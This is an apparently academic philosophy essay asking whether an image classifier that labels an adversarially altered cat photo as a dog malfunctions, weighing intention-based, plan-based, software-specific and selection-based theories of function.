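For Baker, an intention is enough to give an artefact its function. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, require more. They start from the use plan, a series of actions, including handling some object, that someone takes to reach a goal. A plan for making coffee, for example, includes filling the pot with water and putting coffee grounds in the filter. An item has a function only relative to such a plan. On their "ICE theory", a person justifiably ascribes a capacity to an item as its function, relative to a use plan and a body of evidence, if and only if three conditions hold.

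- (I) The person believes that the item has the capacity, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of it.
- (C) The person can justify these beliefs from the evidence.
- (E) The person has communicated the plan and these beliefs to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer holds them.

At the shelter, the plan is to upload a photograph, read the label and file the photograph in the matching folder. The capacity is returning the right label. The volunteers may have only the manual and a few weeks of use as evidence, while the makers have test results. The conditions are easy enough to apply to this plan, although Vermaas and Houkes (2003), in *Developing Plans of Use*, thought that their analysis of designing might suit software less well than household products.

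The condition about evidence excludes functions that rest on wishful thinking. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, describes a mad designer who tries to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. The result is not a spacecraft, whatever the designer intended. The reference to a plan for users excludes private ambitions. Vermaas and Houkes point out that if an engineer designs a laser-guided saw partly to prove her skill, proving her skill is not a function of the saw. Likewise, winning its makers a prize is not a function of a classifier, even if they built it partly for that reason.

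Houkes and Vermaas explain malfunction by comparing proper use with effective use. Use is proper if it follows a socially established plan, which usually comes from recognised designers. Use is effective if it follows a plan that is rational for reaching the goal. Proper use can be ineffective because designers make mistakes, in which case someone may follow the instructions perfectly and still not reach the goal.

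De Ridder noticed that this theory has difficulty with people who know about a fault. Suppose a practical joker removes the microphone from a telephone. Until the owner finds out, he justifiably believes that the telephone can carry his voice, so he can ascribe that function to it and it malfunctions. Once he finds out, he loses that belief, so the telephone seems to lose its function and no longer count as malfunctioning. De Ridder therefore amends the first condition so that the owner need only believe that the telephone should be able to carry his voice, either because it could have done so without the interference or because of what the designers communicated.

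This amendment makes a large difference for classifiers. Researchers have known for years that small alterations can cause programs trained in the ordinary way to make errors, so a well-informed shelter cannot justifiably believe that its program will label altered photographs correctly. The case also differs from that of the removed microphone, because the program never had the capacity to withstand tampering. The shelter can say that the program should withstand tampering only if the designers promised that it would. Without that promise, the shelter has no basis for ascribing this function to the program, even if the makers hoped it would have it.

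### When users can override the makers

On the plan-based view, users' intentions can also give an item a new function. Vermaas and Houkes count anyone who develops a new use plan and communicates it to others as a designer, even if that person has never built anything. One of them used a blow-dryer to soothe a baby with its steady noise. This was rational because it worked, but it was not proper use. De Ridder adds that a use invented by users may gradually become standard, and that their beliefs and actions can then support claims about what the artefact ought to do, just as the designers' can. An item can also have two functions. Houkes and Vermaas treat an aspirin tablet as a painkiller under the plan of taking a high dose now and then for pain, and as a blood thinner under the plan of taking a lower dose daily to prevent blood clots.

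Suppose a pet insurer buys the shelter's classifier and tells its clerks to use it to check that the photographs sent with claims show the right kind of animal. Some claimants have a motive to alter their photographs, so the insurer's intended conditions include tampering, even if the makers never considered it. A vendor's assurance might justify the insurer in believing that the program can label altered photographs correctly. Doing so would then be part of the program's function under the insurer's plan, and the answer *dog* would be a failure to perform it. Without such an assurance, the insurer's plan is a bad one and gives the program no new function. Users can therefore override the makers' intentions, but only with a plan that they share and can justify.

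The philosopher Vaccari objects that the research programme behind this theory views the material side of artefacts in terms of intentions, mainly as a constraint. Classifiers give this objection some support. Nobody planned for the shelter's program to use a faint pattern across the whole picture. The pattern came from the photographs, and on the ICE theory it matters only if it undermines somebody's belief about what the program can do.

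### Three things the makers may have intended

The makers of the shelter's program could have meant it to do any of the following. Each entry in the table is a verdict on the label the program returns.

| What the makers intended | Natural case | Perturbed case |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the recorded label on data like the training data | Success | No failure, because the photograph is outside the intended conditions |
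| Name the animal depicted, however someone has altered the image | Success | Failure |
| Name the animal by the properties people use | Failure, despite the correct label | Failure |

If the makers wanted only to predict recorded labels, the program did well even on the altered tabby. In the two-signal example, a typical attacked cat still has cat's ears, but the average of its weak signals is two standard deviations on the dog side of zero. The ears give log odds of 2.94 in favour of *cat*, and the weak signals give log odds of 8 in favour of *dog*. About 99.4% of ordinary inputs with these readings are dogs, so *dog* is the best answer when the input comes from the usual source.

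Here, "like the training data" means produced in the same way. The altered tabby may look exactly like the training photographs, but the usual process hardly ever produces such an input from a cat. Only about three ordinary cats in 100,000 have weak signals that point so strongly to *dog*. If the makers instead wanted the program to match whatever label a volunteer would write on any photograph at all, *dog* is a failure, because a volunteer would write *cat*. But that is a different and more demanding aim.

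If the makers wanted the program to name the animal depicted, the natural case is still a success, because their aim doesn't specify how the program reaches its answer. The perturbed case is a failure because the animal on the sofa was a cat, a fact that doesn't depend on human sight. The makers do need to limit the alterations, because someone who can change every pixel as much as they like can turn the tabby into a spaniel, leaving no way to recover the original. But they can state the limit as a number, based for instance on how much photographs change when people compress and resend them.

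The wrong label also reflects more than bad luck, because the ordinary classifier in the 2019 experiments got none of the photographs right under the stronger attack. A classifier like it lacks an ability that makers with this aim want it to have, even though it labels unaltered photographs correctly.

The natural case is a failure only if the makers wanted the program to use the properties people use, such as ears and whiskers. Similarly, if a buyer specified a fire alarm that responds to smoke, an alarm that responds to heat instead doesn't meet the specification, even if it sounds at every kitchen fire for years.

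In the two-signal example, the ears point to the wrong animal in 5% of inputs, and the best classifier still labels 89.7% of those correctly by relying on the weak signals. About 4.5% of all inputs therefore get a correct label that the ears alone would not have produced, and makers with this aim have to count each of those labels as a failure. They might be more lenient when the ears point to the right animal, since the visible evidence would have been enough. Requiring the classifier to use only the ears would lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs by about four percentage points.

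Makers who accept that drawback have made the human-perception standard one of their own requirements, perhaps so that volunteers can check the program's work. If the program relies on signals humans can't see, it falls short because its makers chose that standard. It doesn't follow that other programs fall short if their makers didn't choose it.

### Intentions that nobody formed

The makers probably never chose among these aims. They collected labelled photographs, trained the program on them and tested it on more photographs from the same source. These steps fit all three aims equally well, because the aims differ only over altered photographs and how the program reaches its answers, and neither came up.

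People can have intentions that they never put into words. A locksmith may never have thought about bent hairpins, but she certainly intended her lock not to open to one, because the purpose of a lock is to keep out people without a key. A maker of kitchen scales may never have considered that a customer might hide a magnet under the pan, but it would be strange to say he intended the scales to give the right weight anyway. The insurer's classifier is more like the lock, because its users expect some people to try to deceive it, while the shelter's classifier is more like the scales.

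Vermaas and Houkes offer a method for such cases, called rational reconstruction. They describe designing as the series of beliefs, decisions and actions that a rational designer should have gone through, whether or not the actual designer did so consciously. However, people may carry out the reconstruction after something has gone wrong and choose the version that suits them. The vendor may say that it promised only to predict recorded labels, while the shelter may say that everyone wanted the classifier to identify cats correctly.

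One safeguard is to admit only evidence from before the dispute, such as the tests the makers ran, the faults they fixed and the promises they made. Another comes from Vermaas and Houkes's account of design, in which a designer starts with the user's goal and then settles on the closest approximation that is consistent and achievable. The shelter's goal was to have every photograph in the right folder. The makers may have settled for predicting recorded labels on photographs like those they had collected. If so, everyone's wish for cats to be called cats is evidence of the shelter's goal but not of what the makers undertook to achieve.

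Adversarial training can protect the program against alterations, but it lowers ordinary accuracy. If the makers would have refused to accept that loss, they may have wished for a program that withstood tampering, but they did not intend to build one. They could still be bound by what they told the shelter. If they described the product simply as a program that recognises cats and dogs, without mentioning the approximation, they communicated a broader plan than the one they had in mind.

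The hardest intention to attribute to the makers is a tacit one that the program should use the properties people use. Expecting a method is different from intending it, just as a passenger can expect a taxi to take the bridge without asking the driver to. The makers may well have expected the program to look at ears and whiskers, and may have been surprised to find that it did something else. But the loss they chose depends only on the labels, and part of the appeal of training is that nobody has to write down what distinguishes a cat. To attribute the intention, we would need some sign that they cared about the method, such as a record that they rejected an earlier version for relying on the sofa.

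*The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (Dennett, 1990) begins with a remark by the critics Wimsatt and Beardsley that we infer a maker's intention only because the artefact works. This suggests that we could assume a program's makers intended whatever it does well. The program predicts recorded labels on ordinary photographs well, so that would be its function. But anyone who applied this method to a single program could explain away every persistent failure as a sign that the makers had wanted something else.

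The way classifiers are usually built suggests that their makers intend them to predict recorded labels, unless the makers promised more or knew that users would face tampering. Sometimes there is too little evidence to favour any of the three aims. A design theorist should then say that the makers' intentions do not settle whether the answer *dog* was a malfunction.

### When the design leaves something out

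An item can follow its makers' plan and still seem to fall short. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) imagine a cancer-diagnosis system whose design makes it unable to recognise the simplest and most common tumours. The system works exactly as designed, so if the design alone determines what it is supposed to do, it does just as well as a system that finds those tumours. A second version, designed to crash whenever it encounters a simple tumour, also does what its design requires. But surely both systems are supposed to recognise simple tumours.

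The obvious reply is to distinguish the system's purpose from its design. The designers wanted a system that finds cancer, and their design did not achieve this. Baker defines malfunction by the intended function and lists defective design among its causes, so on her view the system malfunctions when it misses a simple tumour. This reply works if the designers overlooked those tumours. But they may have left them out on purpose because another test already catches them. The system would then be performing its intended function, and the hospital that relied on it to find every tumour would have bought the wrong product or believed a misleading sales claim.

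A salesman's claims matter on the plan-based view because doctors who receive a "cancer-diagnosis system" also receive a plan for using it. De Ridder argues that users may take designers at their word because society holds designers responsible for being competent. A designer who secretly added the line that causes the crash could not excuse it by pointing to his private intention, because he communicated a different plan to users. Raji and colleagues do not define a working product as one that meets its vendor's claims, because a vendor may choose specifications that are not enough to solve the problem.

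Simion and Kelp consider a further reply, which they adapt from Katherine Hawley's work on trustworthiness. Just as people take on certain commitments by entering a role, a system might have to find simple tumours because it belongs to the kind "cancer-diagnosis AI". Simion and Kelp object that particular products have design plans but general kinds do not, so the requirement cannot come from a design plan. They prefer to explain it by what such systems did in the past that led to their continued existence.

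A design theorist can answer the objection by drawing on Houkes and Vermaas, who distinguish kinds of artefact by their use plans. Nobody designed cancer-diagnosis systems in general, but hospitals and manufacturers may well share a plan for using them, and finding common tumours would be a central part of it. However, this answer makes the function of a particular system depend partly on an established practice, and not only on what its own makers intended.

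Finally, the design theorist could accept that the system functions properly but say that its design is bad. Floridi and colleagues take nearly this view of a ballpoint pen that writes poorly on most paper. The hospital would still have good reason to return the system, but it would be complaining about the designers' choices rather than a fault in the hospital's copy.

The same replies can be made about a classifier whose makers wanted only to predict recorded labels, but the appeal to a shared plan supports the shelter's case less than the hospital's. Cancer diagnosis routinely involves common tumours, whereas sorting pictures of pets rarely involves altered photographs. Raji and colleagues also class failure under adversarial attack as a problem that appears after deployment rather than a design failure. Buyers could come to expect every image classifier to resist tampering, as drivers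 came to expect seat belts in every car. The shelter's program would then have a defect it does not have now, even if its weights stayed the same.

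## Why software may be unable to malfunction, and what changes with trained models

Every copy of the shelter's program has the same weights, so every copy classifies the altered tabby as a dog, and downloading a new one would not help. Floridi and colleagues argue that a program, unlike a pen or a car, cannot malfunction in the strict sense, because whatever seems wrong with one copy is the fault of its design or of the hardware. This would mean that the classifier is not malfunctioning, but the argument assumes that somebody designed the program's behaviour, and nobody chose the classifier's weights.

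### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi and colleagues distinguish dysfunction from misfunction. An item dysfunctions if it does its job less well than one may expect of its type, like the starter motor with missing teeth. It misfunctions if it can do its job but also has unwanted side effects. Their example is a film camera that takes good pictures but gets hot enough to burn the photographer.

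They treat not burning anyone as a constraint on how a camera does its job, rather than as part of the job. One might object that the job is to take pictures without burning anyone, so the hot camera is doing its job badly. They reply that the list of things a camera should not do has no end, since it also shouldn't smoke, smell or interfere with other appliances.

A side effect counts as a misfunction only if people could avoid it by switching, without extraordinary effort, to a comparable alternative. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor misfunctions, because other ovens cook just as well without doing so. Pollution from a petrol car is not a misfunction, because burning petrol always pollutes. Floridi and colleagues suggest that people may start to count exhaust fumes as a misfunction as clean cars become cheaper.

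### Why they blame the design or the hardware

Each copy of a program is an executable file, and its type is the compiled program it comes from. A copy dysfunctions only if it does its job worse than other copies of the same type. But all the copies run the same instructions, so none can do worse than the rest unless something is wrong with the machine.

Suppose a programmer wants to multiply two numbers but types a plus sign by mistake, so every copy of the program adds. Floridi and colleagues hold that we should judge a copy by what its code specifies. The code specifies addition and the copy adds correctly, so the copy is not malfunctioning, even though the programmer made an error. If the error comes from the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, then the fault is in the compiler, and the same argument applies to it because it is also software.

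They make a similar argument about side effects. In 2008, an update to the online game *EVE Online* used a file called boot.ini, which was also the name of a file the operating system needed to start. Several thousand computers then failed to start. The harm appeared on individual machines, but every copy of the update had the same naming conflict, so there was no normal copy for comparison.

If a faulty download scrambles the weights in a copy of a trained model, that copy looks like a counterexample to the claim that software cannot malfunction. Floridi and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a scratched CD corrupts one instruction. They call it debatable whether the software itself malfunctions in such cases, and their argument depends on attributing the fault to the hardware.

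They also have to reject Millikan's principle that members of any functional category can be defective, and they say so. Someone who agrees with Baker can keep the principle and say that the copy that adds is supposed to multiply but can't. This disagreement matters little for the multiplier, because both sides agree that there is an error and that the programmer made it.

If we judged each copy of the classifier by its own weights, no label could ever be wrong. Floridi and colleagues avoid that result by comparing the design with what the makers wanted. Their argument therefore changes the question from whether the shelter's copy is defective to whether its design contains an error.

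### Comparing one program with another

Floridi and colleagues make an exception for software types, which they say can malfunction in a loose sense. They imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever someone writes in English, switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text. Every copy does this, so no copy is worse than the others. But a rival word processor does the same job without restarting, so by comparison this version of Word misfunctions as a type.

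Floridi and colleagues argue that even if Word were the only word processor in the world, it could still be compared with a possible one that meets the same general specification without the side effect. They still doubt that such a side effect is a genuine malfunction, because it always results from an error in the design or the specification.

If labelling altered photographs is not part of the program's job, then a stranger's ability to choose its answer is arguably a side effect, and we can ask whether it is avoidable. The hardened classifier, an alternative to the shelter's program, withstands most such attacks but is less accurate on ordinary photographs. Whether the side effect counts as avoidable therefore depends on whether the two programs are comparable. The pet insurer might well consider them so. A shelter that has never received an altered photograph might not, and for that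 shelter the weakness would be more like an unavoidable side effect.

De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, object to the whole argument because they think it presupposes that engineers completely control what a machine does and that a program is self-contained. Modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and other programs help create and run it. Its performance can therefore vary even if the hardware works and nobody has made a design error. In a blog post about the paper, de Haas (2025) adds that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, and who could have anticipated it.

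The objection applies easily to the shelter. Suppose its website shrinks each photograph before passing it to the classifier, and an update changes how it shrinks them. The new method might blur a faint pattern that the classifier relies on. The program would then make more errors, even though its weights were unchanged and the machines were working. The website's programmers might also have fully met their own specification.

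### A model without a specification

Before writing a program, engineers usually write a functional specification, which states what the program should do. In *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) argue that a trained model has no such specification of its own, because its behavior emerges from the data during training. They propose judging the model together with the training sample and the "training engine", the process that adjusts the weights. Primiero also co-wrote the earlier argument about software.

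The model can still be wrong. Buda and colleagues themselves write that the model approximates an intended function, and the makers of the shelter's model certainly wanted it to label cats as cats. The labelled photographs convey that aim by example, but examples are a guide only to similar cases, and the sample contained no altered photographs. Buda and colleagues also point out that many models can do equally well on the same test and still disagree about particular inputs.

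This variety allows a kind of dysfunction that ordinary software does not have. Training usually starts from random weights, so ten runs with the same sample and engine will produce ten different models. If we count these models as items of one type, one may be less reliable than the rest even though the hardware works and they all have the same design. That model would be dysfunctional by Floridi and colleagues' definition.

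It would not make the shelter's program dysfunctional, however, because models trained the same way all tend to rely on non-robust features. Even Nakkiran's alterations, which fooled one classifier but not ten others of the same design, do not show that the first was less reliable, because an attacker could presumably find alterations that fool each of the others.

### Errors of design and errors of prediction

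Buda and colleagues locate design errors in the training sample or the training engine. Some are inconsistencies, such as combining a loss that requires a probability with a final layer that can output any number from zero upwards. Others are omissions, such as forgetting to set how many examples the algorithm processes at a time. The data can also be inconsistent or incomplete.

A prediction error is any mismatch between the model's label and the true one. Buda and colleagues consider such errors inevitable, partly because a model learns only an approximation from a limited number of examples. Even an ideal rule, like the best rule in the two-signal example, would sometimes be wrong because unmeasured factors also affect the label.

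They class adversarial examples as errors of prediction and mention a well-known picture of a panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon after a small alteration. The altered tabby fits the definition, since it was a cat labelled *dog*. But the error need not come from a poor approximation or unmeasured factors. The best rule in the two-signal example involves no approximation, yet it gets most attacked inputs wrong because the attacker has changed how the weak signals relate to the label. A classifier that uses only the ears would avoid most of these errors.

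The wrong label, besides being an error of prediction, could therefore be evidence of an error of design, depending on what the makers wanted. If they wanted the program to name the animal even in altered photographs, their sample was incomplete, and adversarial training would have added some of the missing examples. If they only wanted to predict recorded labels on photographs like those they had collected, nothing was missing.

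Some engineers use "malfunction" to mean simply a high error rate. *DataExposer* (Galhotra, Fariha and colleagues, 2020) gives a system a malfunction score from 0 to 1 on each dataset and sets a threshold for acceptable scores. For a classifier, the score can be the share of wrong labels. With a threshold of 0.1, the ordinary and hardened classifiers from the 2019 experiments would both pass on ordinary photographs, scoring 0.047 and 0.092. Under the stronger attack, both would fail, scoring 1.0 and 0.291.

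On this usage, a program can malfunction on some data but not on other data, and the remedy may be to change the data. Galhotra and colleagues give the example of a health monitor designed for weights in pounds, which malfunctions when it receives them in kilograms. The score does not depend on how a classifier arrives at its labels, so a correct label can never raise it.

### The wolf detector that relied on snow

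On Buda and colleagues' account, the natural case can be an error only if it is an error of justification, in which a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Their example comes from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin about a classifier trained to tell wolves from dogs. In the training photographs, the wolves often stood in snow. The researchers used LIME, a technique for finding which parts of an input influenced a model's answer, and found that the classifier relied on the background. Buda and colleagues hold that the classifier made an error even when it labelled a wolf correctly.

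Snow and the faint pattern that the shelter's classifier uses can differ in how well they predict the label once the program is in use. They may seem alike because snow is not part of a wolf, and a pattern across a whole photograph is not obviously part of a cat.

Suppose 90% of the training photographs of wolves show snow, but only 10% of those of dogs do. A classifier that answers *wolf* when it detects snow and *dog* otherwise will be right 90% of the time on these photographs and on test photographs from the same source. If a park ranger then uses it in winter, when 90% of the photographs of either animal show snow, it will be right about 90% of the wolves but only 10% of the dogs, or 50% overall if the two are equally common.

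| What the classifier uses | Photographs like the training sample | Unaltered photographs in use |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 90% | 50% |
| Average of the weak signals in the two-signal example | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The snow is unrelated to the label where the ranger uses the program, even though nobody has tampered with the ranger's photographs. But the weak signals predict the label throughout the data the makers built the classifier for, and they cause errors only if someone alters them.

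Snow is a bad reason for the wolf detector to identify a wolf because the correlation between the two was an accident of how someone collected the photographs. The problem is not that the signal is invisible or fragile, since anyone can see the snow and a tiny change to the pixels would not remove it.

Buda and colleagues' other examples support the same conclusion. They contrast the wolf detector with a model that proposes catalysts for chemical reactions, whose predictions they consider justified by extensive data from earlier reactions. By that standard, a pattern supported by many thousands of labelled photographs would also justify a label. But the wolf detector's training photographs supported its use of snow too, so the data must also represent the conditions in which people will use the program. The wolf detector's fault could equally be called a design error, because its sample contained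 too few dogs in snow.

An invisible pattern can have the same fault. Suppose one volunteer took most of the shelter's cat photographs, and her phone leaves a faint trace in every picture. The trace would predict *cat* in the shelter's existing collection, but not in photographs she took later with a new phone. Labels that depended on the trace would be errors of justification, like the wolf detector's.

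Ilyas and colleagues have some evidence that the patterns in CIFAR-10 are not so local. Their classifier trained on the shifted-label set scored 44% on newly collected photographs, about the same as on the original test photographs. The shelter could similarly test its program on photographs from other shelters and phones. If the program did as well on those, its use of the pattern would not share the wolf detector's fault. Using the pattern could still be an error of justification if the makers had required the program to use visible features.

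### Uses that nobody has forbidden

Buda and colleagues also propose a definition that considers how people use a program. In 2000, Tatsuo Horiuchi began making pictures with Excel's drawing tools, and Onel de Guzman wrote the ILOVEYOU virus, which used macros (small programs that run inside other software) to steal passwords and spread by email. The software's designers had not planned for either use. They later improved the drawing tools and blocked downloaded macros by default.

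Under Buda and colleagues' definition for conventional software, a program miscomputes when it allows a use that its specification explicitly forbids. A use nobody foresaw is not yet a miscomputation, because the program's makers may decide to adopt it, as they did with Excel art.

If we extend Buda and colleagues' definition to the classifier, classifying the altered tabby is not a miscomputation as long as nobody has forbidden altered photographs. Suppose the makers add a warning to the manual not to submit them. On Baker's definition, the wrong label is then not a malfunction, because the warning puts the altered tabby outside the intended conditions. On Buda and colleagues' definition, accepting the photograph is now a miscomputation, because the makers had ruled it out. Baker's definition concerns whether the program can do its job, whereas theirs concerns whether it allows people to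 do something else with it. A vendor could avoid every miscomputation of this kind by forbidding nothing, so Buda and colleagues' definition is a poor guide to whether a program is any good.

An attacker may not have to break any technical rule either. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) classify attacks that slightly alter an input as intentional failures, meaning failures caused by someone trying to subvert the system. But they observe that the attacker needs no special privileges and submits a picture just as a legitimate user would.

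Buda and colleagues add two definitions of miscomputation for trained systems. An implementation miscomputation occurs when part of the system carries out the designer's intentions badly, judged by the facts or by an ideal set of data. An instruction miscomputation is an output that conflicts with what the user asked for or knows. When they asked an image generator for a person holding a knife, it produced cartoon characters holding wooden spoons. The wrong label on the altered tabby photograph would be an implementation miscomputation if the makers meant the program to handle altered photographs, and an instruction miscomputation for a volunteer who wanted to know which animal was on the sofa. The correct label on the original photograph would be neither, unless the makers or the user had also specified how the program should reach it.

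### Malfunction in law and safety standards

The EU AI Act's *Article 3*, as amended in July 2026, defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. That purpose includes the conditions of use that the provider describes in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so the provider cannot rely on an unstated purpose narrower than the one it advertises. The article defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to certain harms, such as a death, but it does not define "malfunctioning". A provider would probably gain little by arguing that its model had worked exactly as trained, because the event could still be an "incident". Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This duty applies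 whether or not the mistake counts as a malfunction.

Safety standards for cars separate the two kinds of problem more clearly. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, while ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), also known as ISO 21448, covers hazards from insufficient specification or performance. If a car's classifier runs exactly as trained but cannot recognise a pedestrian in low sunlight, the problem falls under ISO 21448. Floridi and colleagues would likewise look for the error in the design rather than in the individual car. ISO (2022) still requires the absence of unreasonable risk from both failures and insufficiencies.

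## Function as what training selected

Legal definitions and safety standards measure a system against what somebody specified or promised. Nobody specified the weights in the shelter's program. They have their values because the training algorithm moved them towards values that lowered the loss. On the etiological account, this kind of explanation may be enough to give parts of the program a function that nobody intended.

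### Functions that explain why a thing is there

A child who is told that a honeybee's stinger is for protecting the colony learns something about why bees have stingers. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson, 2012) uses this example to introduce the etiological account and the puzzle it has to solve. Protecting the colony is an effect of having a stinger, and an effect cannot bring about its own cause. The biologist Francisco Ayala answered in 1970 that bees have stingers today because earlier stingers protected earlier colonies, which helped the bees that had them pass the trait on.

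In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright gave a more general version, in which an item's function is roughly an effect that helps explain why the item is still there. Christopher Boorse replied with the case of a hose that leaks poisonous gas in a laboratory. The gas knocks out every scientist who tries to mend the hose, so the leak persists, and Wright's definition implies that knocking out scientists is the leak's function. Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan independently avoided this result by counting an effect as a function only if selection favoured items with that effect over some alternative. The leak was not selected over any alternative, so knocking out scientists is not its function.

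This version also explains how a defective heart can keep its function. That function depends on the heart's ancestry, and a heart too diseased to pump still descends from hearts that selection favoured for pumping.

Paul Davies thinks the explanation fails. Selection favoured only the hearts that pumped, so if the functional kind includes only the favoured variants, a heart that cannot pump is outside it and has no function that it fails to perform. If the kind includes every variant, it is too broad. For example, after soot darkened tree trunks near Manchester, birds caught pale moths more often than dark ones. A kind that included all moth wings would give pale wings the function of hiding moths on sooty bark. Sullivan-Bissett replies that the argument is a problem only for malfunctions with congenital causes, and that a functional kind of intermediate breadth can include traits with those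 malfunctions too.

If a faulty download scrambled a copy of the classifier, that copy would have acquired its defect after training, so on her reading even Davies's argument allows us to call it defective. The shelter's own copy has exactly the weights that training produced. It has a selected function only if training is the right sort of process to give it one.

### Whether gradient descent selects anything

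The usual training algorithm, gradient descent, works on one set of weights. For each weight, it calculates how steeply the loss would rise if that weight alone increased, and then moves the weight a little in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope.

We can follow this in the two-signal example. A common loss for such tasks is the average of ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the classifier's total score multiplied by the correct label y. The push on the weight of a signal f, meaning the slope with its sign reversed, is then

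E[ y · f / (1 + e^m) ].

If all the weights start at zero, m is zero and the push is half of each signal's usefulness, which is 0.45 for the ears and 0.01 for each weak signal. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises the ears' weight to 0.045 and each weak signal's weight to 0.001. After many steps on enough data, the ears' weight settles at 2.94 and each weak signal's at 0.04. These weights reproduce the best classifier, and changing any of them would raise the loss.

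In natural selection, many variants exist at once and some leave more copies than others, whereas gradient descent repeatedly changes a single classifier.

The lack of copying is the smaller problem. Garson argues that functions do not require reproduction. On his generalised theory, a trait's function is an activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Neurons, for example, do not have offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do. In later work, Garson also includes trial-and-error learning, as when an infant discovers that a piercing cry attracts its father more reliably than a softer one.

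The lack of rivals is more serious, because Garson distinguishes selection in the brain from what he calls construction. In selection, the brain typically grows a surplus of connections and eliminates the ones that lose out. In construction, a connection becomes stronger because it is often active, whatever happens to the others. Garson argues that if such strengthening were enough to give a connection a function, nearly every activity-dependent connection would have one, and the problem of the leaking hose would return on a small scale.

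Gradient descent resembles construction in that it strengthens what is useful instead of producing a surplus and pruning it. But frequent use is not enough for gradient descent to strengthen something. A signal could be present in every photograph without training increasing the classifier's reliance on it, because the signal did not help to predict the label.

Whether the signals compete depends on the loss. Garson requires the members of a population to affect one another's chances of persisting. This excludes rocks on a beach, where the soft ones erode and the hard ones remain, but no rock's survival depends on another's, so their hardness has no function. With the simplest loss, which averages −y times the score, the weights don't interact either, because the push on each one is the same whatever the others do. With the loss used here, they do interact. Suppose the ears' weight has already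 reached 2.94 while the weak signals' weights are still zero. The ears now classify most of the photographs correctly, so the push on each weak signal's weight is 0.0019 instead of 0.01.

That is only a weak form of competition. The ears slow the weak signals down, but each weak signal ends at 0.04 with or without them. Competition would be stronger in a network with fewer neurons than features, such as Gorton and Lewis's networks, which had 20 neurons for 100 features.

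Garson's critics doubt that interaction is the right test in any case. Peter Schulte imagines rocks that smash into one another as they roll down a mountain. They affect one another's survival, yet nobody would say that their hardness has a function. Garson concedes that this example requires a substantive revision of his theory. He excludes rocks because biologists do not ascribe functions to inanimate things, apart from artefacts. A classifier is an artefact, so this exclusion does not cover its parts. But Garson built his theory for biology, and it gives us no positive reason to ascribe functions to those parts.

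Building a classifier plainly involves some selection, since makers often train several networks and keep the one that scores best on test photographs. But this selection explains only the features that distinguish the chosen network from the others. If the shelter's program was chosen from ten networks that all relied on invisible signals, the choice can't explain why the program relies on them. Any selected function for that reliance would have to come from gradient descent itself, and a theorist who thinks selection requires competing variants has good grounds for denying that gradient descent supplies one.

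### Functions that come from learning

Other philosophers have looked for functions in learning without requiring a contest. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions from Fred Dretske:

1. An internal state of a system correlates with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

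A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three conditions. It has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view, and it comes to peck in that state because the pellets taste good. Dretske says that the state then represents red pellets. The shelter's program also seems to qualify. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with photographs of cats, and that correlation is why the network has come to return *cat* when the pattern occurs. The conditions don't require the network to detect cats by features that people can see.

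Dretske offered these as conditions for agency, but Butlin objects that they are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets them without pursuing any goal. Butlin therefore adds that an agent's learning must be sensitive to how its outputs affect what it encounters next. A program that learns to play video games from its score meets this condition, but an image classifier doesn't, because its label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

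The objection damages Dretske's theory of agency more than the idea that learning creates functions. A heart is not an agent either, yet it has a function. Butlin holds that training preserves the combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies the others. When a feature becomes stable, its function is to produce the effect that made it stable. On this view, the parts of a classifier can have functions even though the classifier has no goals.

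Butlin grants that the analogy with natural selection is imperfect, because selection acts on populations and learning acts on a single system. He does not need a perfect analogy because, following Nicholas Shea, he treats learning from feedback as a separate source of functions. The leak in the hose also persists because of its effects, but learning from feedback, like natural selection, builds complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes. Learning processes are themselves products of evolution or design.

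The etiological account still has a difficulty with timing, because it identifies functions with past effects, while gradient descent calculates what a change would do before making it. When a weak signal's weight rose from zero to 0.001, the signal had never influenced a label. Its expected effect explained the weight, much as an engineer's plan explains why a part is there.

This difficulty applies mainly to the first few steps. Once a weight has a value, it contributes to the program's scores, which the algorithm uses to calculate the next push. If the weight is too large, the push reverses. A weight that stays near 0.04 for thousands of steps stays there because of what it contributes. That seems enough to say that the weight's effect explains why it is there, even if "stabilised" describes the process better than "selected".

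### Functions inherited from a producer

On Millikan's theory, the weights can also have a function without having been selected themselves. Some things have the function of producing whatever stands in a certain relation to their circumstances. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains this with Millikan's example of a chameleon, assuming for simplicity that its colour changes are for camouflage. The mechanism in its skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. On a green and brown branch, it should produce a green and brown pattern, even if no chameleon has ever produced that exact pattern. The pattern inherits the mechanism's further function of hiding the chameleon from predators.

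In general, an item inherits a function from its producer if the producer performs that function by making items of that kind and made this one in roughly the usual way.

Gradient descent fits this scheme fairly well. People have kept using it because it produces programs that fit whatever labelled examples they supply. Given the shelter's photographs, it should produce weights that separate cats from dogs. Those weights would inherit the further function of labelling new photographs correctly. They would have this function before anyone ran the program, even if training had stopped too early for them to perform it. The scheme therefore allows for a program that is defective from the start.

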